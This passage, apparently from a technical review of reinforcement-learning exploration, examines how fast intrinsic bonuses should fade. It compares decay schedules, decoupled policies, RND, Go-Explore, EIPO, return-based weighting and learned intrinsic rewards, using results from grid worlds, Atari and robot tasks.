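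Schäfer and colleagues designed the other task, Hallway. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and can move left, stay or move right. Reaching the goal for the first time pays 1, and so does every ten steps of staying there. Moving right or staying costs 0.01, and moving left is free. In the version they used to test decay rates, the goal is 10 cells from the start, there are 10 empty cells beyond it, and an episode lasts 20 steps. These rules give three returns that help in reading the results:

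- An agent that walks to the goal and stays there earns 1.8.
- One that reaches the goal and then steps back and forth beside it earns 0.85.
- One that walks past the goal to the far end earns 0.80.

A bonus for new cells pulls the agent past the goal.

### Two ways to change the speed

The count bonus was the usual 1/√N. To change how fast it fades, Schäfer and colleagues varied the amount each visit adds to N between 0.01 and 100. With an increment of 1, the bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 visits. With an increment of 0.01 this takes 10,000 visits, and with 100 it takes one.

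The experiments on bonuses based on prediction errors varied the predictor's learning rate in nine steps from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. A predictor that learns faster stops making errors sooner, so its bonus fades faster.

The researchers trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A2C learns a policy and a value estimate, which it uses to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes, and after every 1,000 the researchers tested it on 8 episodes in which it always took its most probable action. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

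The returns below are averages over all 100 tests, so they depend on both how early an agent learns and how well it performs at the end. An agent that solves DeepSea only in the last tenth of its run averages about 0.1.

### Fast and slow fades in DeepSea

The table gives the average return in the 10 × 10 grid with the count bonus.

| Learner | Increment 0.01 (slowest fade) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 (fastest fade) | No bonus |
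|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PPO | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both learners do worse when the bonus fades slowly. If an agent spreads its million steps evenly over the 55 cells it can reach, it visits each one about 18,000 times. With an increment of 0.01, the agent still collects about 0.74 in bonuses during a ten-step episode at the end of the run, compared with 0.99 for reaching the goal. With an increment of 1, it collects 0.07 in bonuses.

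Even at the slowest fade, all five A2C agents scored 0.99 in the same test during the run. Their average over the whole run was only 0.08, so they either learned the task very late or did not sustain that score.

A2C can solve this small grid without a bonus, so it lost little when the bonus vanished almost at once. PPO never found the goal without a bonus or with the fastest fade. A2C would probably also have failed with the fastest fade in a larger grid, because with N = 14 it scored 0.00 without a bonus and 0.94 with the count bonus at the normal increment.

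For the count bonus, changing the increment should have the same effect as changing the bonus weight. With an increment of c, the bonus after n visits is 1/√(cn), which is the usual 1/√n multiplied by 1/√c, so an increment of 0.01 corresponds to a weight of 10. But A2C averaged 0.47 at a weight of 10 and only 0.08 at an increment of 0.01, probably because some other part of the training set-up differs between the two. These experiments scaled the bonus by a constant factor and did not test a different rate of decline, such as 1/n.

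A2C with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which gives a bonus for failing to predict the results of an action, averaged about 0 at all learning rates up to 10⁻⁷, 0.38 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.96 at 10⁻³. A fast fade did not lower its average. Slowing the predictor prolongs the bonus but also makes it less useful, because a predictor that barely learns keeps making the same errors in the same places, and its bonus cannot distinguish new states from familiar ones.

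PPO's performance peaked most clearly at a middle learning rate with RIDE, a bonus for actions that greatly change what the agent observes. Its average score was 0.00 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, 0.75 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.18 at 10⁻³. A2C with the same bonus scored 0.00 at all nine rates, so the choice of rate was not its main problem.

### Fast and slow fades in Hallway

In the Hallway task, Schäfer and colleagues found that every learner depended heavily on a carefully chosen decay rate. They conclude from both tasks that a slow fade disrupts training, while a very fast one leaves the bonus too weak to guide exploration.

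Their tests of different bonus weights in the same corridor, at the normal increment, show this sensitivity. A2C with the count bonus averaged 0.51 at a weight of 0.1, about 0.85 at weights from 0.25 to 2, 0.32 at 10 and −0.09 at 100. At a weight of 100, the best test score among the five agents was 0.80, the score an agent earns by walking past the goal to the far end.

Even the plateau of 0.85 is less than half of the best possible return. It equals the return from stepping back and forth beside the goal, which Schäfer and colleagues report most ordinary agents learned to do. They suspect that agents rarely discover staying in place because each step of staying carries a penalty of 0.01. A2C without a bonus did no better. Its best test averaged 0.51, which is the average for five agents if three step back and forth and two earn nothing. A faster fade could therefore stop the bonus from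 drawing the agent to the empty cells, but it could not teach the agent to stay, because the bonus rewards reaching new cells and an agent that stays in place reaches none.

### One policy explores and another learns the task

As a remedy, Schäfer and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL), which trains two policies on the same experience. The explorer chooses every action during training and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, and the designer keeps it at the end.

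In the goal-and-loop problem, an explorer with a bonus weight above 0.5 would get more reward from circling the loop than from going to the goal. If it still reached the goal now and then, the task policy could learn that the goal is worth 1 and the loop nothing. The task policy would then have the right objective even if the bonus never faded. But the bonus still determines what data the task policy learns from, and the task policy cannot learn about the goal if the explorer never reaches it.

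Szita and Lőrincz had already separated the two rewards in 2008, following earlier work. Their agent kept separate values for the task and for exploration, and acted on the sum of the two. They also described a version with an adjustable weight on the exploration values, similar to the weight PIES later put on advice, and pointed out that the task values can converge even if the exploration values never do.

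Their method updates the task values on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing the actions that are best for the sum of the two values. The task values therefore estimate how much task reward the exploring agent would earn, and if the designer switches exploration off, the agent has to recompute them for its new behaviour. DeRL instead trains its task policy from the start to do best on the task alone.

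DeA2C and DePPO, two versions of DeRL, correct for learning from another policy's actions. They multiply each update by the probability that the task policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the explorer gave to it. If these are 90% and 10%, the ratio multiplies the update by 9. If the explorer's probability is only 0.1%, the ratio multiplies the update by 900, and one step can outweigh hundreds of others. DeDQN, another version, doesn't need this ratio because it uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best next action whichever action the explorer took.

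The next table gives average returns with the count bonus at its normal increment and weight. The two numbers after "Hallway" are the distance to the goal and the number of cells beyond it.

| Method | DeepSea 10 | DeepSea 14 | DeepSea 20 | DeepSea 30 | Hallway 10-10 | Hallway 20-20 | Hallway 30-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
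| A2C | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.33 |
| DeA2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| DePPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| DeDQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Decoupling helped most in tasks where the bonus lowered returns. In the corridor with the goal 30 cells from the start, the count bonus lowered A2C's return from 0.28 to −0.33, while DeA2C earned 0.55, which is again the return from stepping back and forth. In a 24 × 24 DeepSea and two of the harder Hallway tasks, DeA2C and DePPO reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. But DeA2C did worse than A2C in DeepSea 14 and 20, DeDQN failed in every Hallway task, and no method did well in DeepSea 30.

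DeRL also scored higher than A2C when the count bonus faded slowly. In the 10 × 10 DeepSea, with the count increment that gave the slowest fade, DeDQN averaged 0.85, DeA2C 0.44 and DePPO 0.15, compared with 0.08 for A2C. With the ICM bonus and learning rates up to 10⁻⁷, all three decoupled agents scored about 0, as did A2C.

A drawback of using separate exploration and task policies is instability when the two diverge. In DeepSea 14, some of the drops in DeA2C's return coincided with erratic correction ratios, and results were similar when Schäfer and colleagues capped the ratios. They also trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone, for 20,000 episodes with three seeds, which made the two policies differ more. In DeepSea, the task policy solved the problem although the exploration policy never scored well, but in the corridor with 20 cells on each side of the goal, the task policy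 performed worse.

Penalizing the KL divergence between the two policies kept them close and made returns steadier in both tasks. The penalty can act on either policy, but if it holds the explorer close to the task policy, it probably also limits how far the explorer moves into new states. The method also requires training a second policy.

### Fading the influence of an expert

Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, varied how a bonus for resembling an expert faded. They trained a set of autoencoders on the expert's states, recorded at every fifth step without its actions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After this training, it rebuilds states like the expert's accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, and a small rebuilding error gives a large reward. They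 used soft actor-critic (SAC) to train simulated walking robots for 1 million steps, with five seeds.

The bonus weight started at 1 and was multiplied at every step by a factor just below 1. For each factor, the table gives the final return and the share of the weight left after 1 million steps.

| Factor per step | Weight left | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999995 | 0.7% | not tested | 10,829 | 4,652 |
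| 0.999996 | 1.8% | not tested | 9,378 | 4,804 |
| 0.999997 | 5% | 4,188 | not tested | 4,936 |
| 0.999998 | 14% | 4,439 | not tested | 4,878 |
| 0.999999 | 37% | 5,047 | not tested | 4,951 |
| No bonus | | 4,201 | 11,223 | 3,604 |

The experts scored 4,150 in Walker2d, 7,582 in HalfCheetah and 4,443 in Ant. The HalfCheetah expert was much worse than an ordinary agent, and the faster of the two fades did better in that environment. Malomgré and Simoens conclude that a weak expert requires a fast fade, and that a designer who knows how good the expert is can accurately estimate the right rate.

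The evidence for this is thin because they used that knowledge to choose which rates to test. They never tried a slow fade in HalfCheetah or a fast one in Walker2d. Both HalfCheetah fades scored below the agent without a bonus, so using no expert may have been best there. In Walker2d, the slowest fade did best with over a third of the weight left, so an even slower one might have done better. Its results also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 163 compared with about 1,700 for each of the faster fades. In Ant, all five rates beat the agent without a bonus. Their averages lie within 300 points of each other, which is less than the spread between seeds for most of the rates.

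Malomgré and Simoens also claim that a reward that depends only on the state never changes the best policy. The theorem they cite, by Ng and colleagues, covers only rewards that are differences of a potential, and their own example contradicts the claim. The example has six states in a row. The first three and the last give a bonus of 1, weighted by β, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.99, moving between the first states forever is worth 100β, while walking to the end is worth about 9.5 + 3.9β. Staying is better until β falls below about 0.1. That takes about 460,000 steps with a decay factor of 0.999995, but 2.3 million with 0.999999, more than twice the length of their runs.

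### Constant, linear and exponential schedules

*AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares differently shaped schedules in a system that writes formulas for predicting share prices. The task reward for a formula is its information coefficient, the correlation between its predictions and the returns that follow. One extra reward, with a starting weight of 1, encourages formulas with similar structures to behave similarly. Another, with a starting weight of 0.3, favors formulas that differ from those already found. The comparison used the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, with a test period of 2022 to 2024.

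| Schedule for both extra rewards | Information coefficient | Annual return | Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.043 | 3.26% | 0.69 |
| Linear fade | 0.079 | 7.62% | 1.71 |
| Exponential fade | 0.075 | 7.56% | 1.69 |

The constant schedule probably did badly because the extra rewards are so large compared with the task reward. The system's generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each formula with a probability proportional to its total reward. Suppose one formula has an information coefficient of 0.08 and another 0.02, and both score 0.5 on each extra reward. Under the task reward alone, the system would produce the better formula four times as often as the other. With the extra rewards at full weight, the totals are 0.73 and 0.67, so it produces the better formula only 1.09 times as often. When the weights have fallen to a tenth,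 it produces the better formula 1.7 times as often.

Chen and colleagues also ran the linear version with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.004 for the information coefficient and 0.14 for the Sharpe ratio. The gap between the linear and exponential fades could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and the constant schedule is far larger. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the exact shape of the fade matters little.

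The results also suggest that fading the extra rewards mainly kept them from hurting performance. A version with neither extra reward nor the full system's entropy bonus reached 0.070. Adding the two fading rewards raised this to 0.075, while the full system with constant weights reached only 0.043.

### How far these comparisons carry

Schäfer and colleagues tuned the learning rates and other settings of A2C and PPO with the count bonus at a weight of 1 and the normal increment. This favours the middle of the range over the extremes, which used settings chosen for a different bonus. For Hallway, they tuned in the same corridor they later used for the decay tests. They acknowledge the general problem, and argue that a large search over settings is itself a form of exploration because it can steer an agent towards the solution before training starts.

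Five seeds also give a coarse measurement, because an agent in DeepSea either finds the goal or doesn't, so a single seed can move the average by almost 0.2. The collapse at the slowest increment is much larger than that, but the difference between A2C's 0.99 at an increment of 1 and its 0.92 at 100 is smaller.

None of the three studies varied the decay rate and the length of training together, so they do not show how the best rate depends on that length. A decay factor copied from one run can have a different effect in a longer or shorter one. For example, multiplying the weight by 0.999999 at every step leaves 37% of it after 1 million steps but only 0.005% after 10 million.

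The best decay rate also depends on whether the learner can find the reward without a bonus, as seen with A2C and PPO in the same small grid. A designer can check this by training once without a bonus. If the agent succeeds, the bonus can fade quickly with little risk. If it fails, the bonus must last until the agent finds the reward, but the designer can't tell from that trial how long that will take.

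## Atari games and bonus weights set by the score

In a small grid, a designer can try several decay rates and keep the best one. But researchers who train agents on Atari games usually want one setting for dozens of games, some of which need a lot of exploration and others very little. The best-known exploration bonus for Atari has a fixed weight, and the bonus itself fades as the agent gains experience. Some researchers object that such bonuses fade too early, while others object that they keep distracting agents that no longer need them. Newer methods adjust the weight during training according to the agent's score.

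### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a measure of novelty for agents that learn from screen images. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has random settings that never change, and it converts each image into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to output the same numbers. The bonus for reaching image x is

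‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

the squared distance between the predictor's output f̂(x) and the target's output f(x). The predictor does well on images similar to those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so new places earn larger bonuses.

The target's output depends only on the current image, so the agent gets no bonus for failing to predict a random outcome. Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for failing to predict the features of the next image. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with that bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not predict which room it would be in next. These agents' final scores averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND.

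Burda and colleagues added the bonus to the task reward throughout training with no decay schedule, so it fades only as the predictor improves. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that, unlike a count bonus, this bonus has no well-defined rate of decline, because how fast it shrinks depends on how the network learns.

When the researchers trained on more copies of the game at once, they kept the number of images per predictor update constant, because otherwise the bonus would have faded sooner. The policy still trained on all the data. With 1,024 copies, agents averaged 10,070 points at the end, compared with 7,570 for 32 copies, though the larger runs also used about ten times as many frames. Burda and colleagues argue that the policy has to find and use the bonuses before they disappear, because the bonuses lead to new places nearby.

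They also divide each bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted bonus totals vary, which keeps bonuses on a similar scale across games and stages of training. When the prediction errors fall, this estimate later falls too, so the bonus fades more slowly than the errors do.

As in Szita and Lőrincz's OIM, the agent estimates the value of the task reward and the value of the bonus separately. Because the two are separate, the bonus value can include bonuses from later games, which keeps dying from cutting the agent off from future novelty. The task value counts only rewards from the current game, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again.

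### Scores and dangerous habits

The table gives average final scores after about 2 billion frames, roughly a year of continuous play.

| Game | RND | PPO with no bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

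Burda and colleagues believed that RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. *Go-Explore* (2019) reported a much higher average score in that game, above 43,000, using a search that could restart from saved positions. In 2020, Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep their bonus high. The agent was still earning the bonus, so this is not persistence, but it shows that a bonus that fades on its own can still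 shape behaviour after 2 billion frames.

### When the bonus fades too early

*Go-Explore* introduced the term detachment. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same method, defines it as losing track of places that are worth exploring from. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores part of the left one, wanders into the right one by chance and stays there until it has used up the bonuses. The unexplored part of the left corridor still offers a bonus, but the agent has already used up those along the way there.

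Discounting makes this worse. If the unexplored part is 300 steps away and γ is 0.99, a bonus of 1 there is worth only 0.05 at the start, so a bonus of 0.06 on the next step is worth more. A neural network may also forget the distant bonus. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to this combination of distance and forgetting, since an accurate value is hard to keep for an area that the agent no longer visits. MBIE-EB would not have the forgetting problem, because it keeps its counts in a table.

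Adding a decay schedule to the bonus would not help, because it would also reduce the bonus at the edge of the unexplored area. *Go-Explore* instead keeps an archive of interesting states and the ways to reach them. The agent picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Returning without exploring matters because random actions can knock an agent off a difficult route, a problem called derailment. An agent that acts at random on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step route without a random action 37% of the time. At 10%, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts. According to *First return, then explore*, lowering the random share over training therefore causes heavy derailment early on, while a low constant share leaves little exploration once the agent reaches a new place.

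Another remedy is a bonus that does not fade. *Never Give Up* (Badia and colleagues, 2020) rewards episodic novelty, or how much a state differs from those the agent has already seen in the same episode. This measure resets when the episode ends, so the route back to an unexplored area earns a bonus again in each new episode. The method multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong novelty factor, based on RND, that never drops below 1, so the bonus remains even in a game the agent knows thoroughly.

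A bonus like this never disappears, so preservation in the limit does not apply to any policy that receives it at a fixed weight. *Never Give Up* deals with this by training a family of policies with different bonus weights, one of which is zero. The zero-weight policy learns the task from experience that the others collect, much as in Schäfer and colleagues' decoupled method. Agent57 adds a controller that learns which policy to use, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026). In a game that needs little exploration, the controller can choose the zero-weight policy without a decay schedule.

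### When the bonus does not fade enough

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the bonuses that did well in Montezuma's Revenge also help in other Atari games. They combined the same learner, Rainbow, with several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, RND and the curiosity bonus ICM. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, a tenth as many as Burda and colleagues used. They tuned the settings on Montezuma's Revenge alone and used them for every game.

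In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, where the agent picks a random action with a small probability. The best bonus, a pseudo-count, reached 5,000 points. But in most other games that researchers consider hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar they did much worse.

Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested five games from the original Atari training set, four of which are easy to explore. The pseudo-count bonus lowered scores in all of these except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy. The harm therefore came mainly from the pseudo-count bonus, although the researchers conclude that bonuses are generally detrimental in easy games. Their version of RND also left out the other techniques in Burda and colleagues' paper, such as separate value estimates. They did not test a faded bonus, so it is unclear whether the pseudo-count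 bonus was still too large at the end of training or had misdirected the agents earlier.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison because it changes the reward within a single game. The agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. In one version, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the end. In another, it also earns 0.1 for progress along the path, so the task reward already guides exploration.

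The researchers used two episodic bonuses. E3B rewards the agent at every step for seeing something unlike the rest of the episode, while NovelD rewards it only on the first visit to a place in an episode. With the sparse reward, E3B raised the success rate of RetNet, one of the networks with a memory, from 16% to 56%. With the guiding reward, E3B lowered RetNet's rate from 75% to 61%, while NovelD left it almost unchanged at 78% and raised another network's rate from 67% to 82%. Whether a bonus hurts in an easy task therefore depends on how often it rewards the agent as well as on its weight.

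### A second policy that sets the weight

A designer with one weight for all games has to accept some of each problem. Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), let the agent adjust the weight. (They are a different group from the AlphaSAGE researchers.) Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), begins with a constraint. Write V(π) for the task return of a policy π, I(π) for its total bonus and V* for the best possible task return. The agent should

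maximise V(π) + I(π), subject to V(π) = V*.

It may collect bonuses only if this costs no task reward. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier α, which is never negative:

V(π) + I(π) + α(V(π) − V*).

The agent then maximises the bonus plus (1 + α) times the task return, because αV* is constant. This is equivalent to weighting the bonus by 1/(1 + α). The bonus has full weight at α = 0, half at α = 1 and a tenth at α = 9.

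Nobody knows V* in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. After each comparison, the update is

α ← α − step size × (V(mixed policy) − V(task policy)),

where the mixed policy is the one that also receives the bonus. If the mixed policy earns 2 less than the task policy, α is 1 and the step size is 0.1, α rises to 1.2 and the bonus weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the mixed policy earns more, the bonus weight rises.

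If EIPO used the true V*, the mixed policy could never earn more task reward than V*, so the bonus could only fade. EIPO can strengthen the bonus only because the task policy is imperfect and the mixed policy sometimes finds rewards that the task policy has missed.

The policies take turns acting in the game. While one acts, the other learns from that experience, and they swap when the objective stops improving. Learning from another policy's actions works well only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits the size of the corrections.

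In the goal-and-loop problem, the bonus at full weight makes circling worth 2, compared with 1 for the goal. If α starts at 0 and the task policy has found the goal, the mixed policy circles and earns 1 less in task reward than the task policy, so α rises. Once α passes 1, the loop is worth less than the goal, so the mixed policy goes to the goal. Both policies then earn the same task reward, and α stops rising. The bonus keeps a weight of just under a half, which is low enough to leave the best policy unchanged. But if neither policy has found the goal, both earn 0 and α stays at 0.

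Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus in a small world where the agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal near the top. Red dots appeared at random places in a corridor at the bottom, which kept RND's prediction error high throughout training. Agents with plain RND did worse than agents without a bonus. EIPO strengthened the bonus for the first 500,000 steps and weakened it after about a million, when its agents were regularly earning the task reward. It slightly outperformed the agents without a bonus, some of which may never have found the goal.

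### Results on 61 games

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. All the agents used PPO. The researchers scored the comparison by the probability of improvement, which estimates how often a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game.

| Comparison | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|
| Plain RND over no bonus | 0.49 |
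| EIPO over no bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO over RND with a linear fade | 0.59 |

Plain RND was therefore as likely to hurt as to help. Fading the bonus linearly improved on it, even with the same schedule for every game. EIPO beat the linear fade in about six comparisons out of ten, a consistent but not overwhelming gain. The measure does not reflect the size of each win.

The multiplier α rose over training in most games, so the bonus faded without a schedule. In Carnival, α fell towards the end, and the score jumped as the bonus grew stronger. A fixed decay schedule would have weakened the bonus by then.

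In the games where RND beats learning without a bonus, EIPO averaged 436, RND with a linear fade 384 and plain RND 385, on a scale set by the score of PPO without a bonus. The confidence interval for EIPO runs from 109 to 875, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The decoupled method, which Chen and colleagues adapted to RND, averaged only 1.5.

They also searched for the best fixed weight in several individual games and found that no single weight worked consistently. In James Bond, a large bonus did better than a small one even though the game is easy to explore, so a designer could not have guessed the right weight from the game's difficulty. EIPO still requires choosing a starting value and step size for α. The same values worked across all 61 games with RND, but the gains were less consistent with the ICM bonus.

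### Setting the weight from a team's return

EIPO needs a second policy for comparison, while a simpler rule uses only the return. In *Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation with Decision Awareness*, Lee and Chung found that results with common bonuses in small grid worlds depended heavily on the ratio of bonus to task reward. They then adjusted the bonus weight during training to maximise the task return.

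Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for teams of agents that share a task reward. At each training iteration, the bonus weight is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) / (1 + exp(−κ(R_target − R))),

where R is a running average of the team's return, R_target is a level that the designer chooses, and κ controls how sharply the weight responds. If the return is far below the target, β is close to its maximum, and if it is far above, β is close to its minimum. The weight therefore falls as the team improves and rises again if the team gets worse.

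The formula creates a feedback loop, since the weight affects the return and the return affects the weight. Oh and colleagues prove that the loop settles at a single combination of weight and return, apart from some noise, if

κ(β_max − β_min) × s/4 < 1,

where s is the steepest rate at which the team's eventual return changes with the weight. The condition means that a small disturbance to the weight must come back round the loop smaller than it started. In one of their tasks, eight agents have to pass through a narrow gap. There κ is 0.01 and the weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so s must be below 1,000. Raising the weight by 0.1 may then change the eventual return by at most 100.

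Oh and colleagues say that the condition is easy to meet, and support this with a calculation for their combat games, where returns are below 1. In the narrow-gap task, a team without a bonus had an average return of −1,477, and a team with a fixed bonus weight of 0.1 had an average return of −259. The weights of 0 and 0.1 are at or below the bottom of the schedule's range, but the difference of about 1,200 suggests that the return could also change steeply within that range.

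The proof also assumes that the return depends only on the current weight and random noise, so a team that picked up a bad habit at a high weight would have to lose it as soon as the weight fell. The theorem does not show that the final return is the best possible, or even good. Since β_min is above zero, the bonus never disappears, and some finite-budget bias can remain however long the team trains.

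The full method also sets a separate bonus weight for each agent. An agent whose bonus is steady gets up to twice the team's weight, while one whose bonus fluctuates a lot can get as little as a tenth of it. The table shows average returns over ten runs for the return-based schedule alone and for the full method.

| Task | No bonus | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Return-based schedule alone | Full method |
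|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | 190 |
| Chasing prey | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 4,930 |
| Combat, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.591 |
| Combat, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.447 |
| Walking robot | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,940 |
| Walking robot with ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,846 |
| Running robot | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,870 |

Used alone, the return-based schedule beat the fixed weight only in the three robot tasks, each time by less than the spread between runs. In combat with 27 agents, it did much worse than no bonus. The return there stayed between 0 and 0.45 while the target was 3, so the formula kept the weight at 0.40 throughout. A return-based schedule has no effect if the return barely changes relative to the chosen target. Most of the full method's advantage therefore seems to come from sharing the bonus unevenly between agents.

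### A different weight for each state

Nguyen and Nguyen object to using a single weight for all states, even one that changes during training, because two states can earn the same bonus when exploring from one often leads to a high task return and exploring from the other does not. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network that gives each state its own multiplier between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task return that follows, and a penalty keeps the multipliers close to 1 when the correlation gives no useful information.

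The researchers tested ACWI with the ICM bonus in five grid worlds, with five runs in each. Agents learned faster or more steadily with ACWI than with fixed weights in the four worlds with keys, doors or several rooms. The researchers tracked the multipliers in two of these four worlds, and most ended up close to 0.1.

The bonus needs this help to fade because of how Nguyen and Nguyen normalise it. In every batch of experience, they subtract the average prediction error, divide by the standard deviation and set negative results to zero. However small the errors become, some are always above average and earn a positive bonus. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average bonus is 0.40 in every batch. Prediction errors normally fade on their own, but this normalisation stops the bonus from fading with them, which would explain why it stayed roughly constant in their fixed-weight runs.

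The comparison with fixed weights may be flawed. ACWI multiplies its bonus by a further 0.001, and the paper does not make clear whether the fixed weights of 0.1 to 2 were scaled the same way. If they were not, ACWI's largest weight was a fiftieth of the smallest fixed weight, and its advantage may just come from a smaller bonus.

In a large empty room where the agent earns a reward only at the goal, ACWI had no clear advantage. Most returns were zero, so there was nothing to correlate the bonus with, and the multipliers stayed near 1. Nguyen and Nguyen leave any theoretical guarantee to future work.

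### When the score stops at a poor optimum

These rules all depend on the agent's score, which can stop improving long before the agent has found the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues created such a case with the invisible path, by penalizing the agent 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy never leaves the path, so the penalty does not change it. But an agent that does not yet know the path loses reward for its mistakes, while an agent that stands still loses none.

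Without a bonus, all six types of network ended with a 0% success rate. With E3B or NovelD, the five types with memory succeeded 13% to 59% of the time. Both bonuses kept a fixed weight for the whole run, so the experiment does not show how early they could have faded without the agents getting stuck.

In that situation, the rules would at least not remove the bonus. An agent that stands still has a return of zero, which is below any sensible target, so Oh and colleagues' formula would keep the weight high. If both of EIPO's policies stood still, the gap between them would be zero and α would not change. ACWI would have no correlation to use, so its multipliers would stay near 1.

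A mediocre reward is harder to escape. Suppose a nearby exit is worth 0.6 and a distant one is worth 1, and the agent has found only the nearby one. Under EIPO, both policies soon earn 0.6. If the mixed policy gives up some of that reward to explore, it falls behind the task policy, and α rises and weakens the bonus. The bonus grows stronger only if the mixed policy reaches the distant exit often enough to earn more than 0.6. EIPO's constraint therefore keeps the agent from doing worse than the task policy, but the task policy may keep taking the nearby exit.

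ACWI may even reinforce the mistake, since the states that lead to the nearby exit come before a high return. Unexplored areas have not been followed by high returns, so nothing trains the network to raise their multipliers.

With a return-based schedule, the target determines when the bonus weight β drops. Suppose β ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 and κ is 20. With a target of 0.3, β drops to 0.05 once the agent regularly reaches the nearby exit. With a target of 0.9, β stays at 0.5 until the agent finds the distant exit, then drops to about 0.10. To choose the better target, the designer needs to know that an exit worth more than 0.6 exists.

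Oh and colleagues tried seven targets in the narrow-gap task. The five targets from 200 to 1,000 gave positive average returns, while targets of 50 and 100 averaged −214 and −229. This fits the idea that a low target weakens the bonus too soon, but the evidence is weak because individual runs at those two targets varied by more than 500 points.

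## Intrinsic rewards that are learned

EIPO and the return-based schedules adjust the weight of a ready-made bonus. Other methods learn the extra reward itself during training. An inner loop updates the policy on the task reward plus the learned reward, and an outer loop changes the learned reward to raise the task return. Because the outer loop already fits the learned reward to the task, it is less clear that this reward needs to fade, or that anything will make it fade.

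### The two loops in LIRPG

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, introduced a method called LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient). A neural network with parameters η outputs a reward r_η(s, a) for each action in each state. The inner loop changes the policy's parameters θ with an ordinary policy gradient step,

θ′ = θ + α G(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s),

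where α is the learning rate and G is the discounted sum of the task reward plus β times the learned reward, from that step onwards. (The paper writes the weight β as λ.)

The outer loop asks how the task return V of the new policy would change if η changed. By the chain rule,

∇_η V = ∇_θ′ V × ∇_η θ′.

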